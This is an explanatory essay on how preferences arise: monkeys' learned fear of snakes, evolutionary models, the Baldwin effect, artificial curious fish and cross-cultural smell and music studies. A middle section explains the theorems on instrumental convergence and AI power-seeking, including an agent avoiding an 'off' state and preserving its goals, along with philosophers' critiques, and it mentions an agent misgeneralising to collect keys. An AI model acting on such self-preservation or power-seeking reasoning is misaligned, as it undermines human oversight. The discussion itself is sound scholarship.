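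A frightened monkey might behave differently towards a snake than towards a flower, so Cook and Mineka used video editing to keep its behaviour the same. They filmed two monkeys reacting in terror to a live snake and a large toy one, then replaced the snake in the picture with either a smaller toy snake or brightly coloured artificial flowers. The 22 monkeys in the experiment therefore saw identical displays of fear, but half the films seemed to show a monkey afraid of flowers.

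Over twelve sessions, each monkey watched a terrified monkey for almost two and a half hours in total. To measure fear, the researchers placed a toy snake or flower between the monkey and a piece of food and timed how long the monkey took to reach over the object. They also counted signs of distress, such as grimacing or clutching the cage.

Before the films, both groups reached for the food quickly. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake films took much longer to reach over a toy snake than over a block of wood, and showed more distress. Those that had watched the flower films reached over the flowers as readily as before.

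Another 20 monkeys watched films with both a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. In one version, the monkey on screen was frightened of the crocodile and calm with the rabbit, and in the other it was calm with the crocodile and frightened of the rabbit. Only the monkeys that saw the first version became afraid, and only of the crocodile. Those that saw the second version were slightly calmer around the rabbit than before. They didn't become afraid of the crocodile either, so seeing a frightened monkey isn't enough by itself to make a monkey fear reptiles.

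Mineka and Cook later found that a single session was enough to create a fear of snakes. They also found that monkeys became upset when they first watched a frightened monkey, even if they couldn't see what had frightened it, though this soon wore off. The sight of another monkey's fear may therefore work like a negative primary reward, which the observing monkey learns to associate with the snake.

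Cook and Mineka acknowledged some gaps in the evolutionary explanation. India, where rhesus monkeys evolved, has many venomous snakes, but there is little evidence that crocodiles preyed on the monkeys' ancestors. The monkeys may have treated the toy crocodile as something like a snake. It is also unclear which features they recognised. In surveys, people say they fear animals that look slimy or move suddenly, but the toys didn't look slimy or move suddenly. Cook and Mineka suggested testing monkeys with turtles, and testing primates whose ancestors had lived without dangerous snakes.

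### A bias in fear or in attention?

These results could come from a bias in the fear system that makes it easier to connect fear with a snake than with a flower. They could also come from a bias in attention. If monkeys and people look at snakes sooner and for longer, they will tend to connect whatever happens next with the snake. Evolution would then only have to supply a tendency to look at snakes, like the one newborns seem to have for faces.

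Many studies support the attention bias. *Attentional bias to threat is modulated by stimulus content* cites studies in which adults, children, infants and monkeys reacted faster to pictures of snakes or spiders than to pictures of things like flowers. BrainFacts' *Becoming Afraid* describes a study in which the psychologist Vanessa LoBue tracked the eyes of babies between 8 and 14 months old. The babies noticed snakes faster than flowers but didn't cry or seem upset. LoBue concluded that people are naturally alert to snakes and spiders but not naturally afraid of them, and that this alertness may make the fear easier to learn later.

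The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, by contrast, reported signs of an innate aversion to snakes and spiders in six-month-olds. The babies showed stress when they saw either animal, according to Lab Manager's *Fear of Spiders and Snakes Is Deeply Embedded in Us*. Six-month-olds in Germany have had very little opportunity to learn about snakes or spiders, so the reaction is probably unlearned. But a baby can't report what it feels, and what looks like stress might only be heightened alertness.

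More recent work has compared adults who face very different risks from snakes. Snakebites kill about 12,000 people a year in Africa and hardly anyone in Central Europe, according to *Why Are Some Snakes More Terrifying and What Is Behind the Fear?*. Yet when Frynta and colleagues tracked people's eyes in Somaliland and the Czech Republic, both groups looked more at snakes in threatening postures than at snakes at rest, and cobras drew the most attention. *Towards an understanding of the cognitive mechanisms involved in threat processing* interprets the similarity as support for an evolutionary origin.

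*Hooding cobras can get ahead of other snakes* connects this attention with fear by comparing 20 pairs of pictures, each pair showing a snake in a threatening posture and at rest. The more a threatening posture increased the time people spent looking, the more it tended to increase the fear they reported, with a correlation of 0.62 among Somalis and 0.45 among Czechs. This fits both explanations, since the correlation doesn't show whether the attention causes the fear or results from it.

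People may also have no single fear system that could be biased. *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* reports changes in people's skin resistance, which is related to sweating. People who reacted more strongly to pictures of heights also said they were more afraid. There was no such strong link for pictures of venomous snakes, although people who scored high on a snake-fear questionnaire did react more.

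Attention alone can't easily explain the animal experiments. If monkeys noticed snakes more than flowers, they should also have been quicker to learn that a snake means food. In a companion experiment, Cook and Mineka found that monkeys learned to link food with snakes and with flowers about equally fast. Garcia's rats must have noticed the light and noise, because they learned to avoid them after a shock.

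A more complicated attention theory could still work. Seeing a frightened companion might make a monkey look specifically for something snakelike, just as feeling sick might make a rat think back to what it ate. But an attention system that favours snakes only when there is something to fear is hard to distinguish from a fear system biased towards snakes.

On either explanation, the monkeys inherited something about snakes without inheriting a full fear of them. *Why Are Some Snakes More Terrifying and What Is Behind the Fear?* describes innate fear of snakes as well documented in many primates. That may be true of some species, but in rhesus monkeys the fear seems to be canalised and still learned, since nearly every wild monkey can watch frightened elders. The monkey evidence also suggests that a hardwired detector, such as the one in Byrnes's spider example, might just make fear easier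 to learn, without having to cause it directly.

### When a preference is worth building in

Learning usually involves mistakes, and a built-in preference can be wrong for the world an animal is born into. A simple model shows when each is better. Suppose an animal has to make the same kind of choice T times in its life, such as whether to eat red berries. A learner makes k mistakes at the start and then always chooses correctly. A built-in preference is right in a share p of lifetimes, and in the remaining lifetimes it is wrong every time. It therefore leads to (1 − p) × T mistakes on average, compared with k for the learner. Building the preference in is better when

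1 − p < k/T

If T is 100 and k is 5, k/T is 0.05, so the built-in preference does better if it is right in more than 95 percent of lifetimes.

| Choices in a lifetime (T) | Early mistakes (k) | Building in wins if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.5% |

Learning works better when an animal makes the same choice many times, because the animal can use what it has learned for longer. Prepared learning also reduces the need for a fully built-in preference. If a bias cuts early mistakes from five to one, a built-in preference has to be right 99 percent of the time to do as well.

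The results change if a mistake can be fatal. Let d be the chance that any one mistake kills the animal. The learner survives its early mistakes with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. An animal with a built-in preference is safe if the preference is right, and otherwise it has to survive T mistakes. If only survival counts, building in is better when

p + (1 − p)(1 − d)ᵀ > (1 − d)ᵏ

With T = 100 and k = 5 as before:

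| Chance that a mistake is fatal (d) | Learners that survive their early mistakes | Building in wins if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 92% |
| 10% | 59% | 59% |
| 50% | 3% | 3% |

If the first mistake is always fatal, no learner survives to use what it learned, so a built-in preference is better even if it is usually wrong. The case for a built-in fear can be stronger still, because an animal that avoids something harmless may lose only a meal.

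A young monkey that sees its mother panic can learn to avoid snakes without being bitten, which a solitary animal could not do. For the monkey, k may therefore be close to zero, which could explain why monkeys evolved to learn part of this fear. If they had to learn from their own mistakes, as the model assumes, one might expect them to be born afraid of snakes, since a bite can kill.

### Breeding flies that learn differently

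By 1980, Seligman considered his 1970 paper a failure, even though researchers cited it often. He had hoped they would study how species from different environments differ in what they learn easily, but most kept looking for similarities. It was also easy to invent an evolutionary story after finding that an animal learned something quickly. The biologist Aimee Dunlap called such explanations "Monday morning quarterbacking", according to the University of Missouri–St. Louis.

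Dunlap and David Stephens therefore tried to make prepared learning evolve in fruit flies, in a study published in 2014. They kept populations for dozens of generations with colours and odours that could warn of an unpleasant taste, and varied how reliable each warning was. Flies became better at learning about odours than colours where odour had been the reliable cue, and the opposite happened where colour had been reliable. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what newly hatched or born animals know, cites this as support for the idea that the reliability of past associations shapes what a species learns well.

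Evolution can favour either a fixed preference or a bias in learning, depending on what stays the same across generations. If food smelling of orange were bad in half of all generations and food smelling of pineapple were bad in the other half, a built-in dislike of orange would be right only half the time. But smell would always distinguish the two foods, so a readiness to learn about smells would help every generation. Something similar may be true of rats, since the foods that make them sick vary from place to place but taste is often a useful warning.

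The experiment shows that natural selection can produce prepared learning fairly quickly, but it doesn't show that selection did so for the fear of snakes. Nobody can retest the original flies because Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved populations when it had to shut down during the pandemic.

### How learning can guide evolution

Animals don't genetically pass on what they learn, but learning can still affect which genes spread. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated it with a computer simulation.

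Each simulated organism had a small brain with 20 possible connections and a gene for each one. A gene could switch its connection on, switch it off, or leave it for the organism to set by trial and error. Only one combination of the 20 settings was of any use, so an organism with 19 correct settings did no better than one with none. With 1,048,576 possible combinations, evolution without learning could find the right one only by luck, and in the simulation it never did.

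Learning makes the problem easier because organisms that are partly right can now do better than others. If an organism's fixed settings are all correct, the number of combinations it has to choose from depends on how many are still open:

| Settings left open | Combinations to try |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 2 | 4 |

An organism with ten correct settings and ten open ones has a good chance of finding the solution during its life, so it tends to have more offspring. Offspring that inherit more correct settings find the solution sooner and tend to have even more offspring. Over the generations, much of what the organisms' ancestors had to learn becomes genetically set. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on the simulation, explains that a partial set of the right genes is useful only because the organisms can learn.

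However, evolution didn't build in the whole solution. Once only a few settings were left open, the organisms found the right combination so quickly that there was little advantage in building in the rest. This is another reason a preference can remain partly learned even if the same choice has been right for a very long time.

Hinton and Nowlan also point out that their simulated organisms had to recognise the right combination in order to stop searching when they found it. The simulation therefore starts with something like a primary reward. They suggest that some traits that are now innate may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors had to learn to reach.

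They deliberately chose an extreme problem. If organisms with some of the right genes do somewhat better without learning, evolution can improve them step by step, and the Baldwin effect matters much less. Learning might even slow evolution down, because an animal that can learn the right choice gains less from inheriting it.

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, tested these predictions on fruit flies that could lay eggs on jelly made with orange or pineapple juice. The researchers bred some populations only from eggs laid on orange and others only from eggs laid on pineapple. Half of the populations also had a chance to learn. For the first three hours, the jelly these flies were supposed to avoid contained bitter quinine. The researchers removed the quinine before the flies laid the eggs for the next generation.

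The original flies slightly preferred orange, laying 58 percent of their eggs on it. After 46 generations, Mery and Kawecki tested the flies without quinine to measure their unlearned preference. Among the populations bred to prefer pineapple, those that had been able to learn laid 45 to 52 percent of their eggs on pineapple, compared with 41 to 43 percent for the others. Here learning seems to have helped a built-in preference evolve. But among the populations bred to prefer orange, those that could learn evolved a weaker built-in preference for orange than the others did. An insecticide accident had destroyed 14 of the 39 populations, so the later comparisons depend on few populations. The flies had shown the same pattern before the accident, though.

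Flies in the learning populations also became better at learning, although the same fruit was the right choice in every generation. In the T and k model, a built-in preference always wins if p is 1, but the model assumes that evolution can produce a perfect preference. After almost 50 generations, these flies' built-in preference was still far from perfect. Until it is perfect, an animal that can also learn will make fewer mistakes.

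## Why do some preferences appear in almost every environment without being built in?

Almost everyone who grows up with money wants some of it. Coins are too recent for evolution to have built in a taste for them, or even a readiness to learn about them like the one rhesus monkeys seem to have for snakes. A preference can still become nearly universal in at least three ways:

- Everyone's surroundings may teach the same lesson.
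- The thing may help with almost any goal, so people who want very different things all have a reason to want it.
- A general way of learning may tend to produce the preference, even though nothing in it refers to the thing that people or animals end up preferring.

### Lessons that every environment teaches

Every adult was once an infant whom somebody fed and carried. Gravity works the same way everywhere, so every child who learns to walk falls over, and no child gets unlimited food or attention. Children everywhere can therefore learn to prefer staying near a familiar adult, standing on firm ground, and keeping hold of things that other people also want. It's hard to find out how much of these preferences they learn this way, because researchers can't ethically raise a child without caregivers and have no practical way to raise one without gravity.

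*Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2024) describes an experiment in which Engeszer, Ryan and Parichy raised newly hatched zebrafish for several months with companions of one of two colourings. The fish could then choose between a shoal with the familiar colouring and one with the other. They spent about 62 percent of their time with the familiar shoal, whatever their own colouring.

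Wild zebrafish presumably grow up mostly among other zebrafish, so nearly all of them could come to prefer their own kind without any gene that specifies what their kind looks like. Such a preference is canalised (it develops reliably), but only as long as the young grow up among their own kind. Monkeys raised without seeing faces came to look at hands instead, which may be a similar case.

Companions may teach skills as well as preferences. UC San Diego's *Researchers identify brain circuits tied to the behavior of schooling fish* reports that glassfish, tiny relatives of the zebrafish, schooled very poorly if they had not grown up in groups. But they processed the sight of other fish less maturely than fish raised in groups did, so they may have wanted to follow companions but lacked the ability.

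### Useful for almost any goal

One person wants money to buy a boat and another wants it to feed the poor, so a shared lesson doesn't fully explain why both want it. Money is useful for both goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this idea to intelligent agents in general. Researchers now call it instrumental convergence, the tendency for the same means to be worth pursuing for many different goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow lists the means Bostrom had in mind: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

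A simple case shows how this works. Suppose someone has to choose between option A, which leads to one outcome, and option B, which lets them pick from three others. We know nothing about what this person wants, so we draw the value of each outcome independently from the same distribution, and we assume that no two values are equal. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the best. Three of them are behind B, so B is the right choice three times in four. If B led to n outcomes, it would be the right choice with probability

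n / (n + 1)

which is 90 percent for nine outcomes and 99 percent for ninety-nine.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general version. The lead author is the same Alex Turner who argued that genes can't reach learned concepts. In this model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives some reward. The power of a state s is

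power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where the average runs over the different goals an agent might have. V(s) is the total reward an agent with a particular goal could collect from s onwards by always choosing well. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which doesn't count because the agent is already there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future matters, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

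If each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such rewards averages 2/3.

The main theorems don't require an even spread of rewards. If the four outcomes in the simple case are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign those values, and 18 of them put the 4 behind B. Turner and colleagues proved something similar for any set of rewards. If the futures open after one action include a copy of the futures open after another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Some further conditions apply, such as that the agent can't reach the same states by a different route.

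If an agent cares about its average reward over an endless future, most reward functions make it best to avoid a state it can never leave, as long as enough other states are available. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

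Turner and colleagues proved this only for agents that choose perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found the same tendency in many imperfect decision-makers, as long as they are "retargetable", meaning roughly that giving them a different goal changes what they do. The original paper conjectures, but does not prove, that such agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense.

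### Are real goals like random draws?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. If my favourite outcome is behind A, it makes no difference to me that 18 of the 24 arrangements would have put it behind B. The count helps predict my choice only if I was equally likely to have any of the 24 arrangements. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to give an AI a good reward function. Evolution didn't produce human wants at random either.

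Gallow has a similar doubt, since an AI trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. But Gallow sets this aside and asks what would follow if desires were random. In a single choice between two acts, with nothing to decide afterwards, random desires would favour each act equally often. In other situations, Gallow finds only three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later.

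The simple case involves the bias towards more choices. Gallow illustrates it with a game in which the player is offered a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes, a player with random desires has only a one in ten chance of wanting the first one most, and so will usually wait on the first day.

However, a bias towards more choices can work against survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Only one plan begins with staying safe, while many begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent with random desires would be more likely to play, other things being equal. This result depends on safety ending the choices. In ordinary life, staying alive usually leads to more choices, so the example does not show that survival and keeping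 options open often conflict.

The biases can also conflict. Replying to critics in *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow says that there are more plans that involve gaining power, but that their results are less predictable, and admits to having no idea which bias would outweigh the other. Gallow considers the bias towards keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, because abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to it.

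Thorstad also questions the counting of states. Suppose engineers replace an AI's "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the AI can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. But a sensible agent would presumably regard all of these states as much the same, in which case we can't infer much about what it will choose from the number of states.

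The simple case has the same weakness. If the three outcomes behind B are nearly identical grey jumpers, their values will rise and fall together, and B will be the right choice only about half the time. Having more options makes B more attractive only to the extent that the chooser cares about the differences between them.

Another problem is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but doesn't try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because other things matter more. We can add a cost to the simple case. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and choosing B costs c, B is the better choice with probability

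3/4 − c + c⁴/4

| Cost of choosing B | Chance that B is still the better choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |

A penalty equal to a quarter of the gap between the worst and best possible outcomes is enough to cancel the advantage of having three outcomes to choose from instead of one.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea, and one of the results doesn't depend on random goals. Suppose three people want a boat, a university degree and a trip around the world. Each of them can aim for any one of these, but they don't always get what they aim for:

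| | Chance of getting what one aims for | Chance of getting each of the other two instead |
|---|---|---|
| Without savings | 50% | 25% |
| With savings | 80% | 10% |

Savings improve the prospects of all three people, and of anyone else who isn't completely indifferent between the outcomes. Tarsney proves that an agent that maximises its expected satisfaction will always choose an option like this, which expands what it can achieve whatever its goals are. The agent will even accept some small risk to get such an option. But these options are rare, because most choices close off some possibilities. Tarsney also proves that nobody can rank all options by how much power they give without knowing something about the agent's goals.

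Gallow and Thorstad mainly want to show that these arguments don't prove that AI would seek power at humanity's expense. A much weaker claim is enough to explain why most people want some money. The explanation is more convincing because human goals aren't random. Many of them involve food, shelter or other people's help, all of which money can buy. Usefulness can't easily explain why some people keep accumulating money they will never spend.

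### When a means becomes an end

In the learning rule from the juice example, V is a single number, which doesn't record why a cue was worth anything. Suppose someone has learned that a poker chip buys food, so that V = 1, and then the shop closes for good. If α is 0.1, V is still 0.9 after one failed attempt to spend the chip and about 0.35 after ten. In this simple model, a miser who never tries to spend a chip gets no prediction error to correct the learned value, so V stays at 1.

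Chimpanzees can learn to value chips too. Natural History's *Pick from the Past* describes experiments at Yale in which chimpanzees could exchange white poker chips for food. They never touched brass slugs, which could not be exchanged for anything. The researcher, John Wolfe, then tested whether they would work for chips. He gave them a "Work Machine" that at first let them take one grape each time they lifted a handle. Later, they lifted the handle for chips as well. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite this work among studies showing that chimpanzees respond similarly to a token and the food it represents.

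Some writers took the chimpanzees' work for chips as a sign that the chips were symbols to them. According to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner disagreed and trained a rat to do something similar. Ordinary reward learning seems to be enough to explain the behavior. But as long as the chips could still be exchanged for food, the chimpanzees' work didn't show that they wanted chips for their own sake.

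A stricter test is to make the reward worthless and see whether the animal still works for it. In a standard experiment, researchers train rats to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they make the rats ill after eating that food until the rats refuse it. When the rats get the lever back, pressing it no longer delivers anything. Moderately trained rats press much less than before, but rats with a lot of training often keep pressing, even though they would not eat the food if it came.

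Stored values can explain this. The rats fell ill away from the lever, so nothing had lowered the value that pressing had acquired. The salt-starved rats instead responded to what the lever was worth to them now when they approached it despite having learned to avoid it. Animals can apparently use either current or past value, and long training makes them rely more on the past. Still, a rat that presses out of habit may not want anything. It has a preference in the sense of a lasting tendency to choose, but that doesn't mean it values what it chooses.

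Artificial agents can make the same kind of mistake. Thorstad describes one that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects this to happen less often as systems become more capable and learn from a wider range of situations.

### Artificial fish that came to prefer their own group

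A preference can also arise from the way an animal learns. McGraw and colleagues tested this by building artificial fish that had no reward for company and raising them in simulated tanks. Each fish saw the tank through a small forward-facing camera and could swim forward, stay still, or turn. A neural network with random starting connections controlled its movements, and reinforcement learning adjusted the connections to increase its reward.

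The only reward was for curiosity. A second network in each fish made predictions, such as what the fish would see next, and the fish got more reward when the predictions were further off. In the terms of the juice example, the surprise was r. The researchers tried four versions, which differed in what the network had to predict.

They first checked whether the fish would form groups, using twenty fish in one tank and comparing them with earlier data on real zebrafish. The earlier researchers had described the real fish with a simple rule. If a fish has N₁ companions on one side and N₂ on the other, it turns towards the first side with probability

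p × N₁/(N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p) × 1/2

where p is the share of its time that it spends responding to others. In real zebrafish, p rose from 0.01 at six days old to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. An adult with two companions on its left and one on its right would thus turn left about 59 percent of the time. The artificial fish began by moving at random, but by the end of training their p was at least as high as that of the adult zebrafish, with all four kinds of curiosity.

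The artificial fish didn't behave exactly like real ones. When the other side was empty, real fish were as likely to turn towards one companion as towards three, whereas artificial fish were more likely to turn towards three. Artificial fish tended to swim in front of or behind each other, while real fish also often swam side by side. The researchers think this is because real fish have an eye on each side of the body.

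The test of group preference copied the zebrafish experiment by Engeszer and colleagues. Four orange fish grew up together in one small white tank and four blue fish in another. The researchers then stopped all learning and put each fish between an orange shoal and a blue one a thousand times. They ran two controls, one with fish raised alone and one with fish whose curiosity reward was a thousand times weaker.

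| Fish | Preference for the familiar colour |
|---|---|
| Real zebrafish | About 62% of their time |
| Artificial, raised in a group | Almost all of their time, for most fish |
| Artificial, raised alone | Little or none |
| Artificial, with very weak curiosity | Generally none |

*Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) reports an earlier version of the experiment and gives more detail on individual fish. The eight fish spent an average of 85.9 percent of their time with the familiar colour. Five spent more than 90 percent, and the other three spent between 55 and 63 percent. All eight had the same design and the same kind of tank, so the differences must have come from their random starting connections and what happened to each of them. When the researchers put all eight into one tank, the fish separated by colour.

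It seems odd that curiosity would produce a liking for the familiar. McGraw and colleagues suggest that the other fish were the least predictable things in a bare white tank, so each fish learned to keep them in view. The fish learned this with companions of one colour and then stopped learning. If they had continued, they would probably have looked for something new instead of developing a lasting preference for their own group.

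The fish got no reward during the test. Like the rats that kept pressing the lever, they were doing what had brought rewards during training. The experiment therefore depends on tankmates of one colour, a reward that made the fish interested in them, and an end to learning, which turned that interest into a habit.

Curiosity seems to be essential in these simulations. *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021), an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, varied the size and design of the networks. Even small networks learned to group. The only version that didn't had the weakest curiosity reward, a hundredth of full strength.

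The researchers conclude that evolution would not have needed to discover a special mechanism for social behaviour. That is possible, but quite a lot was still built into these fish:

- a reward for surprise, strong enough to drive learning
- a body, a camera and a small set of movements
- a network designed for processing images
- a date on which learning stopped, which the researchers chose to imitate a critical period

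The bare tanks also helped, since they gave the fish little else to look at. The fish formed groups in a more realistic simulated ocean too, with shadows and drifting particles, but the researchers tested the preference for familiar colours only in fish raised in bare tanks. McGraw and colleagues suspect that the artificial fish had stronger preferences than real fish because they never had to eat or escape from anything.

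They also acknowledge that they have shown only that curiosity and reinforcement learning can produce such preferences, not that real fish acquire them this way. A zebrafish might have an inborn attraction to other fish and learn only which colouring to look for. It is also unclear whether real fish ever stop learning these preferences. Harvard MCB's *How Experience Shapes the Social Brain* reports that zebrafish larvae quickly adjust their social preferences to how crowded their recent groups were. The larvae may be too young for their learning to have stopped, but the result suggests that at least some social preferences in real fish remain adjustable for a while.

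### Is the fear of death wired in?

Fear of death is a harder case because the evidence is mostly theory. Turner's argument about genes gives one reason to doubt that the fear itself is innate, since children have to learn the concept of death. But an animal can avoid dying without having the concept. A mouse that runs from an expanding dark shape is responding to something its senses can detect, and so is a person who gasps for air. Reactions like these protect against many common causes of death.

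The thought of death could become frightening by association with reactions such as panic. If Byrnes is right about Thought Assessors, imagining a drowning would activate concepts that the brain has already linked to panic. Children everywhere can also learn that people and animals die and don't come back, and many see adults grieve. Fear of death would then be partly learned, but from experiences found in every environment.

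Another reason to avoid death is that most plans fail if the planner dies. Tarsney argues that a dead agent can no longer influence anything, whereas a living agent could usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and has other options too. This reasoning can apply even to an agent that feels no fear. Turner and colleagues note that in Atari games, staying alive helps both a player that wants to finish the game and one that only seeks surprises.

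Survival doesn't serve every goal. A parent may be able to save a child only by dying, and Gallow points out that an agent whose sole goal is to die has no reason to survive. But for most people at most times, survival is about as widely useful as anything.

These explanations make different predictions. If people feared death only because it would interrupt their plans, they should fear it less once they had finished those plans or trusted someone else to finish them. A painless death in their sleep should also seem as bad as a violent one that interrupted the same plans. If the fear came only from built-in reactions to danger, a painless death should hardly frighten anyone. Many people seem to dread both but dread the violent one more, which suggests that plans and built-in reactions both contribute. This is only an everyday observation, though, and can't show how much each contributes.

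Plans also don't explain why people lie awake over a death that is decades away and can't be prevented. This dread doesn't help with any goal. It may be another case of a stored value that has outlasted its use. Someone who has spent a lifetime treating death as the thing to avoid might still find the thought of it terrible even when they can do nothing to prevent it.

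## What do comparisons between cultures and between twins show?

If most people fear death because of their genes or because of experiences that everyone has, the fear should appear even in societies that have had little contact with each other. Researchers have looked for this kind of agreement in simpler preferences by testing how people in very different places respond to smells, chords and questions about money. Researchers study twins, by contrast, to learn why people in the same society want different things.

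### Ten smells in nine societies

Some Swedes love fermented herring, which smells revolting to many other people. In *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022) tested whether culture determines which smells people like. They studied 225 people from nine non-Western societies, ranging from rainforest hunter-gatherers to city dwellers in Mexico and Thailand. Each person sniffed ten pens, each containing a single kind of molecule, and lined them up from most to least pleasant, so people could take part even if they didn't use numbers or rating scales.

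| Source of the variation in rankings | Share |
|---|---|
| The smell itself | 41% |
| The individual | 54% |
| The culture | 6% |

The figure for individuals includes noise as well as personal taste, since someone who ranked the pens twice might well order them differently the second time.

To check that the method could detect an effect of culture, the researchers relabelled the smells differently for each society, as if the societies had different tastes. Culture's share then rose to 41 percent. When they shuffled people between societies at random, culture's share was still 2 percent, so the real effect of culture may be smaller than 6 percent.

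A computer model also predicted the rankings from the molecules' chemical structure. It was trained only on New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other molecules, yet its predictions matched each society's average ranking better than a randomly chosen member's ranking did.

In *Is the Perception of Odor Pleasantness Shared Across Cultures and Ecological Conditions?*, Sorokowski, Misiak and colleagues (2024) emphasized the differences more. They collected ratings of 15 smells from 582 people in Poland, Malaysia and three small-scale societies. The smell itself explained only 14 percent of the variation in ratings, and the rater's society explained 7 percent. The Yali of New Guinea liked the smell of onion much more than the other groups did, and the Tsimane' of Bolivia liked leather but disliked coffee.

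The two studies agree more than this suggests. The 7 percent reflects how much each society liked the smells overall, which Arshamian's method couldn't measure because everyone had to assign the same ten ranks. Local tastes for particular smells, such as the Yali's liking for onion, seem to account for roughly another 7 percent in Sorokowski's data, close to Arshamian's 6 percent for culture. Ratings also vary because some people like almost everything, which reduces the share of the variation that the smell itself can explain.

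In the four societies where Sorokowski and colleagues measured familiarity, it predicted liking better than either the smell or the society did, explaining 37 percent of the variation. People may come to like smells they know, but they may also be more likely to say they know a smell if they like it.

Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, tested whether adults disagree about smells more than young children do, as one might expect if people gradually learn their culture's tastes. They studied 394 people aged 3 to 81 in Tanzania, Pakistan, Papua and Scotland. The four groups ranked eleven smells in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.79. All of them liked fish least, though the Hadza of Tanzania gave it about 48 points out of 100 and the Pakistanis gave it 14. Ratings varied about as much among children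 as among adults, so there was no sign that tastes diverged with age. But even the youngest children had already eaten their families' food for years, so much of the learning could have happened earlier.

### Chords in the Amazon

Western listeners find some combinations of notes pleasant, or consonant, and others unpleasant, or dissonant. The frequencies of consonant notes tend to form simple ratios, such as 3:2, and many scientists assumed that everyone innately prefers consonance. Researchers could test this assumption with the Tsimane' because their music has no harmony and many of them had heard little Western music.

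In *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception* (2016), McDermott, Schultz and colleagues played sounds over headphones to 64 Tsimane' villagers and to people in the United States, the Bolivian capital and a small Bolivian town. Everyone rated each sound on a four-point scale.

| Listeners | Consonant over dissonant chords | Smooth over rough tones | Laughter over gasps |
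|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong preference | Preference | Preference |
| Bolivian city and town | Weaker preference | Preference | Preference |
| Tsimane' village | None detected | Preference | Preference |

The Tsimane's responses to laughter and gasps showed that they understood the task. Their responses to rough tones showed that they could also have preferences about unfamiliar sounds. Two very similar frequencies produce an unpleasant flutter when they reach the same ear, but much less of one when each goes to a different ear. The Tsimane' disliked the flutter, as others did.

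The researchers also checked whether the Tsimane' could hear what makes a chord dissonant. In a second study, they played six frequencies together and asked whether there was one sound or two. Putting half of the frequencies out of tune makes them seem like a separate sound, and the Tsimane' noticed this much more often than chance. Even those who did best on this test were indifferent to dissonance. In the same study, the researchers combined recordings of Tsimane' songs to make harmonies. American musicians preferred the consonant versions of these unfamiliar songs, but the Tsimane' again had no preference.

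McDermott and colleagues concluded that the preference for consonance is unlikely to be innate and probably comes from hearing particular kinds of music. If so, Tsimane' people with more exposure to the outside world should have started to develop it. In *Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians* (2025), McPherson-McNato, Undurraga and colleagues asked 107 villagers sixteen questions about things like phones, trade, Spanish and Christian hymns, then divided them into more connected and less connected halves. The more connected half slightly preferred consonance, and the other half showed no detectable preference.

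That result is weaker than it sounds, because the difference between the two halves wasn't statistically significant for chords or pairs of notes. It was significant only for single tones, whose frequencies either did or didn't fit together harmonically. Better evidence is that Tsimane' people who had moved to a nearby town clearly preferred consonance. They may have differed from the villagers in other ways, but exposure to different music is the most obvious explanation.

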